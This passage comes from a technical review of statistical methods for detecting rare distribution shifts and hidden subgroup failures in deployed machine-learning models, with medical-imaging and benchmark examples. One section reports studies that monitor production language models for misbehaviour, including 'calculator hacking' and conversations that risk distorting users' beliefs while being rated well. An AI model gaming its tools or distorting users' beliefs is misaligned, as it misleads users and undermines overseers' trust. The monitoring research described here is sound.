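| KS, ten measurements with Bonferroni correction | 600 | 59,900 | 6.0 million |
| Classifier accuracy, half of each sample for training | 620 | 61,800 | 6.2 million |

The classifier figures are optimistic because a real classifier has to learn the difference first. If 1% of a batch of 10,000 images has changed, the training half gives the classifier about 50 changed images among 5,000 to learn from.

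However, the 1/ε² rate comes partly from using accuracy as the score. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Stimper and colleagues, 2022) shows that accuracy is 1/2 plus half the difference between the two samples in the classifier's average yes-or-no output. They recommend comparing the average of its continuous scores instead. In their analysis, power depends on √N times a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the difference in average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

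Using the classifier's scores without rounding them can greatly reduce the number of inputs needed to detect blank frames. A good classifier gives an ordinary image a score close to 1/2, because the image could have come from either sample. Rounding turns these scores into yes or no almost at random, so each ordinary image adds as much noise as a coin toss. Without rounding, ordinary images add almost no noise if the classifier gives them all nearly the same score and gives blank frames a very different one. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about √(ε/2), and the formula gives N = 12.4/ε, or about 1,200 held-out inputs at ε = 1% instead of 62,000. This works only if the classifier has learned to recognise blank frames. It cannot help when the changed inputs overlap with the rest, because every test then needs a batch of order 1/ε².

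### Tests on altered images

Rabanser and colleagues provided the benchmark that later teams have rerun. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Their ten kinds of shift included added noise, rotations and zooms, changes designed to fool a classifier, and the removal of images from one class. They ran each shift at fractions of 10%, 50% and 100%, with batches of 10 to 10,000 images and five random splits of the data.

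Their best method passed each image through a classifier trained for the ordinary ten-class task. It then ran a KS test on each of the ten output probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction. The table shows the share of runs in which this method detected the shift.

| Affected fraction | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
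| 100% | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

With 1,000 images, the best version of MMD detected 44% of the shifts that changed 10% of the images. Rabanser and colleagues suggested that outlier detection might suit this case better.

The 10% row averages over changes of very different strength. With 10,000 images, the method detected the strongest noise in every run, at all three fractions, but detected the weakest noise in only 10% of runs. A detection rate of 0.66 is therefore not an operator's chance of catching any particular shift.

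The percentage also does not always refer to the whole batch. One of the ten shifts rotates, moves or zooms half of all images in every run, and the 10% refers only to images also removed from class 0, the digit zero in MNIST. Another uses a batch of only class 0 images and applies the image changes to 10% of them. In both cases, far more than 10% of the batch differs from the reference sample, and the method detected the shift in every run with 1,000 images or more. Without these two shifts, the average for the 10% row falls from 0.54 to about 0.43 at 1,000 images and from 0.66 to about 0.58 at 10,000.

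The error is in the opposite direction when the only change is removing images from class 0. That class makes up about 10% of the images, so removing a tenth of it lowers its share to 9.1%. This is the closest the benchmark comes to a rare shift. Even with error-free counts of each class, detecting the drop with 80% power would require about 16,400 images in each sample, more than the largest sample in the experiment.

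Kübler and colleagues reran the benchmark with software that selects and tunes a classifier automatically. With 10,000 images, their test on raw pixels detected 87% of shifts across all fractions, compared with 79% for the KS method. With 1,000 images, the two detected about the same share, at 67% and 70%. Rounding the classifier's scores to yes or no reduced detection from 61% to 51% at 500 images, but only from 87% to 86% at 10,000.

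For some shifts, the choice of features mattered more than the choice of test. For the weakest noise, the same automatic test detected 80% of shifts with 10,000 images when it used raw pixels and 3% when it used the output probabilities of the ten-class classifier. Those probabilities hardly change under slight noise, so a monitor that uses only the model's outputs can miss it at any realistic batch size. With small batches, the output probabilities often worked better, because a classifier trained on ten numbers per image has less to learn.

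In 2026, Pullu and colleagues reproduced part of the benchmark, and their detection rates differed from the originals by 0.03 to 0.05 on average. They also plotted the median p-value for each kind of shift, which shows the effect of ε more directly. For added noise, the median p-value from KS tests on individual pixels was below 5% from 50 images upward when all images were noisy, from 200 when half were, and only at 10,000 when 10% were.

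These numbers fit the 1/ε² rule well. Halving the fraction should require four times as many images, and it did. Reducing it from 50% to 10% should require 25 times as many, or 5,000, but the experiment tested no sample size between 1,000 and 10,000. At ε = 1%, the rule gives roughly 500,000 images, though the medians behind this estimate combine three noise levels and two data sets. A median p-value of 5% also means that the test detected the shift in only about half of the runs, not 80%.

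For rotations, shifts and zooms, the median KS p-value fell below 5% from 500 images upward when half of the images had changed. The inverse-square rule predicts that 12,500 images would be needed if only 10% had changed. Consistent with this, none of the reproduced tests reached the 5% threshold at that fraction with up to 10,000 images. The median p-value also did not fall below 5% at any sample size when a tenth of class 0 was removed.

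### A test on 137.5 million rows

These benchmarks don't show whether more data would solve the problem. Pullu and colleagues tested this on a table of about 137.5 million rows that feeds the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They divided the table into 50 consecutive buckets of about 2.75 million rows and compared each with a fixed reference sample, which had 100,000 rows for MMD with random Fourier features.

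The table records no outcomes, so the team created an artificial yes-or-no target. At first, the target followed a rule based on visual similarity, which gave "yes" in about 22% of rows. Partway through the table, the target in some rows began to follow a rule based on text similarity, which gives "yes" in about 45%. The features did not change, so the tests could detect the shift only because the target was one of the eleven columns they compared. A monitor that checks only inputs could never detect such a concept change.

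In the stronger scenarios, where the change flipped the target in 5.2% to 10.3% of all rows, MMD flagged 80.4% of the changed buckets and 3.2% of the unchanged ones. In the weaker scenarios, where the change flipped the target in 0.29% to 0.57% of rows, MMD flagged none of the changed buckets. Another test, which averages the distance between the samples over random directions, flagged 10% to 17% of changed buckets, not much above the 8% to 10% it flagged among unchanged ones.

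The percentages of flipped rows are averages over the whole table, including the buckets before the change. By the study's formula, at full effect the change alters about 26% of a bucket's targets in the stronger scenarios and 1.4% in the weaker ones. MMD therefore failed to detect a change to 1.4% of the targets in buckets of 2.75 million rows.

Squared MMD is proportional to ε², which explains much of this. The weaker change is 18 times smaller, so its squared MMD is 324 times smaller. If the strong change just reached the team's alarm threshold of 0.003, the weak change would produce a squared MMD of about 0.00001, which is below the average of about 0.0002 in unchanged buckets.

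More rows would hardly have helped, because different parts of the table also differ naturally. The team set the threshold from 29 unchanged buckets. One of these largely determined the threshold because its statistic was about 20 times the average, which the team attributes to daily patterns in traffic. A much simpler test, comparing the share of "yes" targets, might have done better. In the weaker scenarios, that share rises from about 22% to 22.6%, which is more than four standard errors with 100,000 reference rows. This calculation assumes independent rows and no natural drift in the share, so the evidence would be weaker in real data.

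Pullu and colleagues therefore treat the result as a failure of this setup rather than a fundamental limit. They ran each scenario once and tested none between the weaker and stronger ones, so the study does not show what fraction of inputs must change for detection to become reliable.

Separate KS tests on each column failed in the opposite way, raising an alarm in every bucket, whether or not it had changed. Two columns contained identifiers, one with about 5.9 million distinct values and the other with about 183,000. The team had used the first 10,000 rows of the reference table and the first 20,000 rows of each bucket, and the identifiers differed systematically between these samples. The KS gap was about 0.20 for the identifier columns in every bucket, compared with about 0.06 for the target. Because the test statistic is the largest gap over all columns, the target's gap had no effect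 on it.

With eleven columns and these sample sizes, the Bonferroni threshold is a gap of about 0.021. Without the identifiers, a gap of 0.06 in the target would have triggered an alarm, but the weaker change's gap of about 0.006 would still have gone unnoticed. Pullu and colleagues have not yet separated the effects of the identifiers and the uneven sampling. An operator can avoid both effects by leaving identifiers out and drawing the reference sample and the batch in the same random way.

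### Retinal photographs from a single group

The results of Koch and colleagues' retinal experiments seem more encouraging. Their classifier-based test compares average scores instead of accuracy. With 1,000 images, 500 for training and 500 for testing, it detected shifts in image quality and in co-morbidities such as cataract in every trial.

In each of these experiments, the whole batch came from one group. The table shows how much this raised the group's share from its share of the test images. The last column gives the detection rate with 500 test images and the number of training images used to obtain it.

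| Group that fills the batch | Usual share | Rise in share | Detection by the classifier-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with co-morbidities | 10% | 90 points | 100%, with 500 training images |
| Images of the lowest acceptable quality | 40% | 60 points | 100%, with 500 |
| Women | 60% | 40 points | 79%, with 30,000 |
| Latin American patients | 70% | 30 points | close to 100%, with 2,000 |

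These are prevalence changes, but large ones, of 30 to 90 percentage points. When the batch came from a single ethnic group, all the tests performed better if that group was less common in the reference sample. Koch and colleagues suggest that images from such groups resemble a new kind of input. Another reason, based on the formula (ε − ε₀)², is that the change in prevalence is larger for these groups. A batch of only Asian patients raises their share by 95 points, while a batch of only Latin American patients raises theirs by 30. MMD and the KS test on the model's outputs both failed to detect the shift to Latin American patients.

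The team also tried milder shifts by giving low-quality images 5, 10 or 100 times their original sampling weight. If "low-quality" meant the lowest acceptable grade, even the mildest shift raised these images' share from 40% to about 77%.

The classifier-based test and the KS test both detected the co-morbidity shift in every trial with only 100 test images. If the shift were rare, with the share of these patients rising from 10% to 11% instead of 100%, the difference between the distributions would be 90 times smaller. A test whose required sample size grows with the inverse square of this difference would need 8,100 times as many images, or 810,000 if 100 was the minimum needed for the original shift. The true figure could be lower, because fewer than 100 images might have been enough.

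Training the classifier would also become harder. In their 2023 paper, Koch and colleagues trained it on all 78,126 training images. With 500 test images, it detected the sex shift in every trial, compared with 79% of trials in the later paper, which used 30,000 training images. Every training image from the batch was of a woman. If the changed group makes up 1% of a batch, collecting 500 training images from that group takes 50,000 images, and the 500 are not labeled as belonging to it.

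## Why average performance metrics miss rare, costly failures

With labels, the operator can compare the model's answers with the correct ones instead of looking for changes in the inputs. This also exposes concept changes, which no test on inputs alone can detect. But operators usually summarise the results in a single average such as accuracy, and a group that makes up 1% of inputs has only 1% of the weight in that average.

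### A fall from 95% to 50% in one group

Suppose a model is right in 95% of cases in every group. Something then changes in a group that makes up 1% of inputs, and the model's accuracy there falls to 50%, which for a yes-or-no question can be as bad as guessing. Overall accuracy falls to

0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 50% = 94.55%.

A dashboard that rounds to whole percentages shows 95% both before and after.

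To detect the difference between two accuracies p₁ and p₂ with 80% power, the operator needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

labelled cases in each sample. For 95% and 94.55%, that is about 38,000. An operator who knew the old accuracy exactly would still need about 19,000. In a batch of 10,000, the expected number of errors rises from 500 to 545, but the difference between two such batches varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 31. The test then has only 30% power.

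A service that receives 2,000 inputs a day takes 19 days to collect 38,000, and someone has to label every one. Over those 19 days the model makes about 190 errors in the affected group, instead of the usual 19.

If the operator compares accuracy only within the group, the same formula gives 12 cases per sample. The normal approximation is unreliable here because 12 reference cases contain fewer than one error on average. Fisher's exact test, which uses the exact probability of each way the errors could divide between the two samples, requires 17 cases per sample. It takes about 1,700 inputs to find 17 members of the group, but if each input's group is already recorded, the operator only has to label those 17.

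The table shows the same fall from 95% to 50% in groups of different sizes.

| Group's share of inputs | Overall accuracy after the fall | Labelled cases per sample, overall accuracy | Inputs per sample that contain 17 group members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.5% | 520 | 170 |
| 1% | 94.55% | 38,000 | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 94.955% | 3.7 million | 17,000 |

The third column grows as 1/ε² and the last as 1/ε, as with the average sharpness of mammograms.

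### When some errors cost far more than others

Accuracy also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose an ordinary error costs 1 unit and an error in the affected group costs 100. Before the change, the expected cost per case is

0.99 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.0995.

When accuracy in the group falls to 50%, the overall error rate rises by only 9%, from 5% to 5.45%, but the expected cost rises to 0.5495, about 5.5 times its earlier value.

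The operator can monitor the average cost per case instead of the error rate. The average cost rises by 0.45 units, a hundred times the rise in the error rate, though costs also vary much more from case to case. With the variances of the costs (5.04 before the change and 49.7 after it), the formula gives about 2,100 labelled cases per sample, compared with 38,000 for the error rate.

That figure is rough because the costs have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very costly errors make up much of the total. A reference sample of 2,100 cases contains about 104 ordinary errors, which together cost 104 units, and on average about one error in the group, which costs 100 units. However, 35% of such samples contain no error in the group and 28% contain two or more, so the measured average cost can easily be half its true value or 50% above it.

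A reference sample with no costly errors is particularly misleading because it makes costs seem to vary very little. If the operator sets the alarm threshold from that sample, a single costly error in the next batch looks like a rise of about seven standard errors. Yet 65% of unchanged batches of this size contain at least one. Calibrating the test by shuffling the pooled cases avoids these false alarms. The operator can also use an exact test to compare the number of costly errors in each sample, which has about 78% power with 2,100 cases per sample. The normal approximation is therefore close in this example, but it could be far off with even fewer costly errors.

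The exact weight matters less than one might expect. If errors in the group had a weight of 10 instead of 100, the operator would need about 2,500 cases per sample. Raising the weight above 100 hardly reduces the sample size, because the group's errors already account for nearly all the variation. The sample size then grows as 1/ε, since using a heavy weight is nearly the same as looking only at the group.

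Weighting one group's errors heavily can make failures in other groups harder to detect. Suppose accuracy falls to 50% in a different group that makes up 1% of cases, and whose errors cost 1 unit each. The costly errors in the first group then only add noise, and detecting the failure from the average cost takes about 3.9 million cases per sample, a hundred times as many as detecting it from unweighted accuracy. An operator who monitors costs should therefore keep monitoring the unweighted error rate too.

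### Error-rate detectors on a benchmark of small groups

Standard detectors for streams of labelled data also rely on overall error rates. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) tested four of them, developed between 2004 and 2016, in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*. DDM raises an alarm when the error rate rises too far, while EDDM monitors the distance between consecutive errors. HDDM and FHDDM use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray by chance, and FHDDM applies it to short windows of data.

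The benchmark consists of artificial loan applications and ten alternative rules for approving them. In each experiment with drift, the researchers chose a random subgroup, such as applicants in a certain range of ages and postcodes, and gradually switched it from one rule to another. A simple decision tree, trained on 10,000 applications under the old rule, then classified 200 batches of 1,000. The subgroups ranged from 1% to 100% of the data. The researchers ran 100 experiments for each size, half of them without drift.

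All four detectors were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up about 10% of the data or more, but none was satisfactory for much smaller groups. The false-alarm rate barely changed with group size, so the poorer results came from missed changes. DDM detected changes reliably in smaller groups than the other detectors did, and EDDM needed the largest groups. In one example, accuracy fell to zero within a subgroup that made up 2% of the data, but overall accuracy fell by only about two percentage points.

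Giobergia and colleagues searched for each detector's best settings on the same benchmark, so poor settings can't explain the misses. The detectors also received labels immediately, which few medical services could match. But some of the changes may have been nearly harmless, since two approval rules can agree on many applicants in a subgroup. The 10% limit could therefore be higher or lower elsewhere.

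Lack of data may not be the whole explanation either. The stream contained 100,000 labelled cases on each side of its midpoint. By the formula above, comparing the two halves would be enough to detect a fall from 95% to 50% in a group making up 1% of cases, even if the change were gradual. The detectors probably lose some power because they test the data as they arrive.

### Hidden stratification in medical images

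A model can also fail in a small group from the start, so its average performance is already misleading in the validation study. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visually distinct conditions, and no one has recorded which condition each case has.

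A well-known example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which can be fatal if untreated. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. When a radiologist reviewed the errors of a widely used chest X-ray model, many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images by whether a drain was present, and 80% of the pneumothorax images had one.

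The team measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those in untreated patients, who had no drain and most needed a diagnosis. When the model predicted a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% of the time if there was not.

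The table adds two other X-ray tasks from the study.

| Task and measure | Overall | Group | Group's share of positive cases | Result in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, AUC | 0.87 | No chest drain | 20% | 0.77 |
| Hip fracture, sensitivity | 0.981 | Subtle fractures | 6% | 0.900 |
| Hip fracture, sensitivity | 0.981 | Cervical fractures, at the neck of the thigh bone | 13% | 0.911 |
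| Abnormal bones and joints, AUC | 0.91 | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 0.76 |

Only 38 of the 643 hip fractures were subtle, so the 0.900 sensitivity depends on about four missed cases. Those four were still about a third of all the fractures the model missed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider the result for degenerative joint disease clinically unimportant, because the condition is rarely urgent. They are more worried about the pneumothorax result, because serious disease is often less common than mild disease and so has little weight in an average.

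In a more recent study of 223,228 chest X-rays, overall accuracy was misleading even before the images were divided into groups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts. On the 22,281 test images, the model was 87% accurate but missed more than half of the enlarged hearts (sensitivity 0.47). These figures and the specificity of 0.94 imply that about 15% of the images showed an enlarged heart, so always answering "no" would have been about 85% accurate. When similar images were grouped automatically, accuracy in the worst group was 61%.

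Choosing the model with the highest average accuracy can mean choosing one that misses more cases of a particular condition. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, divided equally among seven findings. MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, 70% against 62% for the runner-up, Lingshu. But MedGemma detected only 38% of the 432 pneumothoraces, while Lingshu detected 67%. On a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined every pneumothorax, MedGemma detected 47% and Lingshu 86%, though Lingshu also raised more false alarms (25% against MedGemma's 5%).

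Two other models in the study, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces. Their overall accuracies were 53% and 52% on a test where guessing scores 50%, so the averages were already a clear warning, although Kale and Bajwa present these models as the clearest case of a failure that an average conceals. The comparison between MedGemma and Lingshu is better evidence, because a buyer looking only at the averages would have chosen the model that misses more pneumothoraces.

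### Rare failures in deployed language models

These medical results come from test sets, but some of the best figures for systems in everyday use come from companies that run large language models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts, which made the responses worse. The fault began on 5 August 2025 and at first affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change on 29 August to how the company distributed traffic made the fault more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

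Users complained throughout August, but Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where they can detect routing faults.

It is unknown how much worse the misrouted responses were. If their accuracy had fallen from 95% to 50%, detecting the fault from overall accuracy would have taken about 59,000 labelled responses per sample when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and about 230 when 16% were. Comparing responses by type of server could have revealed the fault much sooner. An average over requests also understates how many people the fault affected, since about 30% of those who used the company's coding tool in this period had at least one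 request misrouted.

Reviewing a random sample of traffic can reveal rarer failures if the sample is large enough. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases, using another language model to check responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. To predict how often a new model would misbehave in real use, they had it answer real messages sent to its predecessor. They tested this retrospectively on earlier models. For GPT-5.4, they finalised the predictions before looking at the results from real use, though they had updated the method after the model's release.

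The largest error in the GPT-5.4 predictions was for a behaviour called calculator hacking. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the rate in real use was 35.2. Most of the error was attributed to differences between the simulation and the real service. Even at the higher rate, a random sample of 1,000 responses would probably contain no cases.

Suppose the rate of this behaviour rose from 1.7 to 35.2 per 100,000 between two periods. To detect the rise, an operator would need about 26,000 responses per sample if they counted the behaviour separately, but about 6.7 million if they tracked only a total error rate of 5% that included it. Williams and colleagues set a detection threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehaviour. At that rate, an operator needs about 54,000 responses for an 80% chance of sampling even one case, and a reviewer still has to recognise it.

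When cases are rare, a reviewer's false positives can outnumber them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages, or about 10 in 100,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A reviewer that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages would add about 100 false cases to those 10. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably.

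OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen for their difficulty. On more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. If an improvement of that size were limited to 0.01% of messages, the overall success rate would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points. The improvement is obvious on the difficult conversations, but the failure rates measured there do not apply to ordinary traffic.

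Average user ratings can rise as a rare problem becomes more common, so an operator who relies on them could mistake the change for an improvement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They measured the potential for harm, not harm itself. The most common severe form, a risk of distorting users' beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, with higher rates in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs were rated positively more often than average.

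### Testing correctness together with the inputs

Dolin and colleagues propose two tests for labelled medical data. The first raises an alarm only if average performance has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point, it would treat the fall from 95% to 94.55% as acceptable, however many labels the operator collected.

The second test defines a variable Z that equals 1 when the model's answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong. It compares the two periods on the joint distribution of Z, the inputs and clinical information such as age. This can reveal a failure that doesn't affect average accuracy. If accuracy falls to 50% in the 1% group but rises from 95% to about 95.45% everywhere else, overall accuracy stays at 95%. The joint distribution still changes, because a larger share of the errors now falls in the 1% group.

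The chi-square divergence shows how much information the average discards. In the original example, the divergence is about 0.0004 for Z alone and 0.043 for Z together with group membership, a hundred times as large. Even an operator who knows the old distribution exactly needs at least about 6,000 labelled cases to detect the change from Z alone. For the joint distribution, the total variation distance gives a stricter bound than the chi-square divergence. That distance is 0.01 × 0.45, or 0.0045, so the operator needs at least 308 cases.

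A practical test may need far more cases than this minimum. If the operator trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and judges it by its accuracy, the test requires about 305,000 held-out labelled cases (about 153,000 from each period), even if the classifier is perfect. That is four times as many as comparing overall accuracy requires. MMD has a similar problem, since its squared value is proportional to (0.01 × 0.45)², or about 0.00002.

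Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that tests on many variables need larger samples and can have low power. They suggest labeling the most informative cases, and they describe finding the affected subgroup as an open problem. The test also needs correct labels from both periods, so it cannot start until enough of them have arrived.

An alarm from the joint test does not always mean that the model has got worse. If a hospital begins to see more elderly patients, the joint distribution changes even when the model is as accurate for each age group as before. The operator still has to check whether accuracy has changed within any group or only the mix of patients has changed.

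## Tests designed for changes in a small part of the data

Global tests need large batches to find rare shifts because most of the inputs they compare have not changed and only add noise. A test can avoid much of this noise by comparing only inputs that would be unusual in the reference sample, or only regions where the batch and the reference sample differ. Such tests need no labels, and the operator does not have to know in advance which group will change.

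### Counting outliers

An outlier detector scores each input for how unusual it is and flags those above a threshold. It always flags some normal inputs too, so a single flag is weak evidence of a shift, but the operator can count the flags in a batch and test whether there are more than usual.

Suppose a new kind of input makes up 1% of a batch, and the detector flags 90% of the new inputs and 5% of normal ones. The overall flag rate rises from 5% to

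0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 90% = 5.85%.

An operator who knows the normal flag rate and tests only for a rise needs a batch of about 4,300 inputs for 80% power. If a higher threshold cuts the flag rate on normal inputs to 0.1% and the detector still catches 60% of the new ones, the shift raises the overall flag rate from 0.1% to 0.7%. The absolute increase is smaller, but the rate is seven times its usual level, so about 600 inputs are enough, with an alarm at the third flag. This figure comes from an exact binomial calculation, because an unchanged batch of that size contains fewer than one flag on average.

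Let h be the hit rate (the share of new inputs that the detector flags) and f the false-flag rate (the share of normal inputs that it flags). The overall flag rate rises by ε(h − f), and in a batch of n inputs it varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(f/n). As long as false flags outnumber hits, the required batch size is roughly proportional to f/(ε²h²). Raising the 5% detector's hit rate from 90% to 100% reduces the batch from 4,300 to about 3,400, but halving its false-flag rate reduces it to about 2,200. The hit rate also has little room to improve, while the false-flag rate can fall a hundredfold. Once hits far outnumber false flags, the required batch size grows only as 1/(εh).

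The maximum acceptable false-flag rate depends on ε, the fraction of new inputs in the batch. If ε is 0.1%, even the stricter detector produces more false flags than hits, and it needs about 22,000 inputs, compared with about 409,000 for the detector with a 5% false-flag rate.

These calculations also assume the hit rate is known, which is risky for a change nobody has seen yet. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports tests of 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks of medical and industrial images. Changing only the colour of an artefact changed how well the methods detected it. Performance dropped more for methods that rely on a network's internal features than for those that rely on its confidence. An operator who measured a 60% hit rate on one kind of artefact could get a much lower rate on another.

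### Groups already present in the reference sample

More basically, outlier counts can miss an increase in a group that the reference data already includes. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Hidden in Plain Sight* with handwritten digits. They used ODIN, a detector that flags an image when a classifier is not confident about it. When they left the digit 5 out of the reference data, ODIN flagged 80% of fives at a threshold that flagged 5% of normal images. When the reference data included fives, it flagged only 4% of them.

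A batch of only fives would therefore produce slightly fewer flags than a normal batch. Other detectors gave similar results because no single image in such a batch is unusual.

Suppose instead that the share of fives rises from 10% to 11%. At these flag rates, the overall flag rate would fall by about 0.01 percentage points, and detecting that would take tens of millions of images. Detecting the rise by counting the images that the classifier labels as fives would take only about 15,000 images in each sample. Outlier counts are suited to detecting new kinds of input and changes within a group that make its members look unlike anything in the reference sample. To detect a change in a group's prevalence, the operator needs a test that compares whole samples.

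### Higher criticism

An operator who counts outliers has to pick a threshold, and the best one depends on how rare the changed inputs are and how far they have moved. Higher criticism is a test that checks every threshold. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who explained the idea to his students in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and finds 11 results significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance alone.

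Tukey proposed measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance, in standard deviations. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, take the largest such excess over a whole range of significance levels. To apply this to a batch, the operator

1. converts each input's score into a p-value, the probability that an unchanged input would score at least as high;
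2. sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ ≤ p₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₙ₎;
3. calculates

HC = max √n × (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎)/√(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)),

where i runs from 1 to some fraction of n, often half.

Suppose that 130 inputs in a batch of 10,000 have p-values of at most 0.01, where chance would produce about 100. The excess is 3.0 standard deviations. If eight of those inputs have p-values of at most 0.0001, where chance would produce one, the excess at that threshold is 7.0 standard deviations. Higher criticism uses the larger excess. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not divide each gap between the observed and expected counts by its own standard deviation.

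Searching over thresholds raises the critical value needed to keep the same false-alarm rate. At a 5% rate, a one-sided test at a single threshold raises an alarm at 1.645 standard deviations. For higher criticism, Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated a critical value of about 4.75. It is this high mostly because the smallest p-value can produce a huge statistic by chance. They often recommend a modified version that ignores p-values below 1/n, which lowers the critical value to about 3.2 or 3.3. The difference is larger for an operator who tests often and so wants a lower false-alarm rate. At 0.1%, the critical values are about 5 for the modified version and over 30 for the original.

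### The detection boundary

Donoho and Jin's theory shows how far the changed inputs must move before any test can find them. Unchanged scores follow a standard bell curve, and a fraction ε of scores come from the same curve moved up by some distance. The theory writes the fraction as ε = n^(−β) and the distance as √(2r ln n), so a larger β means rarer changes and a larger r means stronger ones. The boundary is

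- r = β − 1/2 when β is between 1/2 and 3/4;
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))² when β is between 3/4 and 1.

As n grows, the best possible test makes almost no errors if r is above the boundary and does no better than guessing if r is below it. That test normally requires the operator to know ε and the distance. Higher criticism has the same boundary but requires neither value. A test that uses only the most extreme score has the same boundary only when β is at least 3/4. Cai and Wu show that higher criticism also matches the best possible test's boundary for many distributions other than bell curves.

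In a batch of 1,000,000 inputs of which 251 (0.025%) have changed, β is 0.6 and the boundary is at r = 0.1, a distance of about 1.7 standard deviations. At that distance, the changed inputs raise the average score by 0.0004 standard deviations, while chance makes the average vary by 0.001. A one-sided test of the average has 11% power, even if the operator knows the old average exactly. With only 16 changed inputs, β is 0.8 and the boundary is at about 2.9 standard deviations.

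The boundary is asymptotic, however, and is still not a good guide at a million inputs. At a shift of 1.7 standard deviations, higher criticism does hardly better than a test of the average. In theory, the most informative threshold is twice that shift, or about 3.3 standard deviations. About 440 unchanged inputs, give or take 21, lie beyond it, and the changed ones add only about 12. By a rough calculation, the modified test reaches 80% power when the 251 changed inputs shift by 2.6 or 2.7 standard deviations. That is still far better than a test of the average, which requires a shift of almost ten.

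Donoho and Jin warn that the required sample sizes "can become enormous" close to the boundary. In one of their examples, β = 1/2 and r = 0.05. The boundary is at r = 0, so in theory detection should succeed once the sample is large enough. But even with ten billion observations, the expected excess at the best threshold is 2.3 standard deviations, below the about 2.5 that higher criticism typically reaches by chance.

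The advantage over a test of the average is also much smaller when changes are less rare. The batch of 10,000 with 100 changed inputs has β = 1/2, where the theory of rare changes begins. If the operator knows the distribution of unchanged scores, higher criticism can detect a shift of about two standard deviations in this batch, while a one-sided test of the average can detect a shift of 2.5.

### When the reference is itself a sample

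So far, we have assumed that the operator knows the exact distribution of scores for unchanged inputs. In practice, the operator estimates p-values from a reference sample of unchanged inputs. If b of the m reference inputs score at least as high as a new input, the new input's p-value is (1 + b)/(m + 1), so no p-value can be smaller than about 1/m. With 10,000 reference inputs, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001. An input four standard deviations above the mean has an exact p-value of about 0.00003, but its estimated p-value can't be lower than about 0.0001, which is the exact p-value of an input only 3.7 standard deviations above the mean.

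Suppose the operator pools and sorts the scores from a batch of 10,000 and a reference sample, then counts how many of the highest scores come from the batch before the first reference score appears. The count needed for significance at 5% must allow for chance variation in the reference sample as well as in the batch.

| Reference inputs | Highest scores that must all come from the batch |
|---|---|
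| 1,000 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 2 |

With 1,000 reference inputs, a run of 31 batch inputs at the top could still occur by chance. At less extreme thresholds, using a reference sample of m inputs multiplies the variance of the excess by about 1 + n/m, where n is the batch size. A reference sample the same size as the batch doubles the variance, while one ten times as large adds only 10%. The operator should therefore use a reference sample at least ten times as large as the batch, and larger still if the evidence is likely to lie in the extreme tail.

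*Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (2020) adapts higher criticism to comparing two samples. At every threshold, the test finds the proportion of each sample's scores beyond it, then divides the difference between the two proportions by a standard deviation calculated from the pooled data. It assumes nothing about the distribution of the unchanged scores except that it is continuous.

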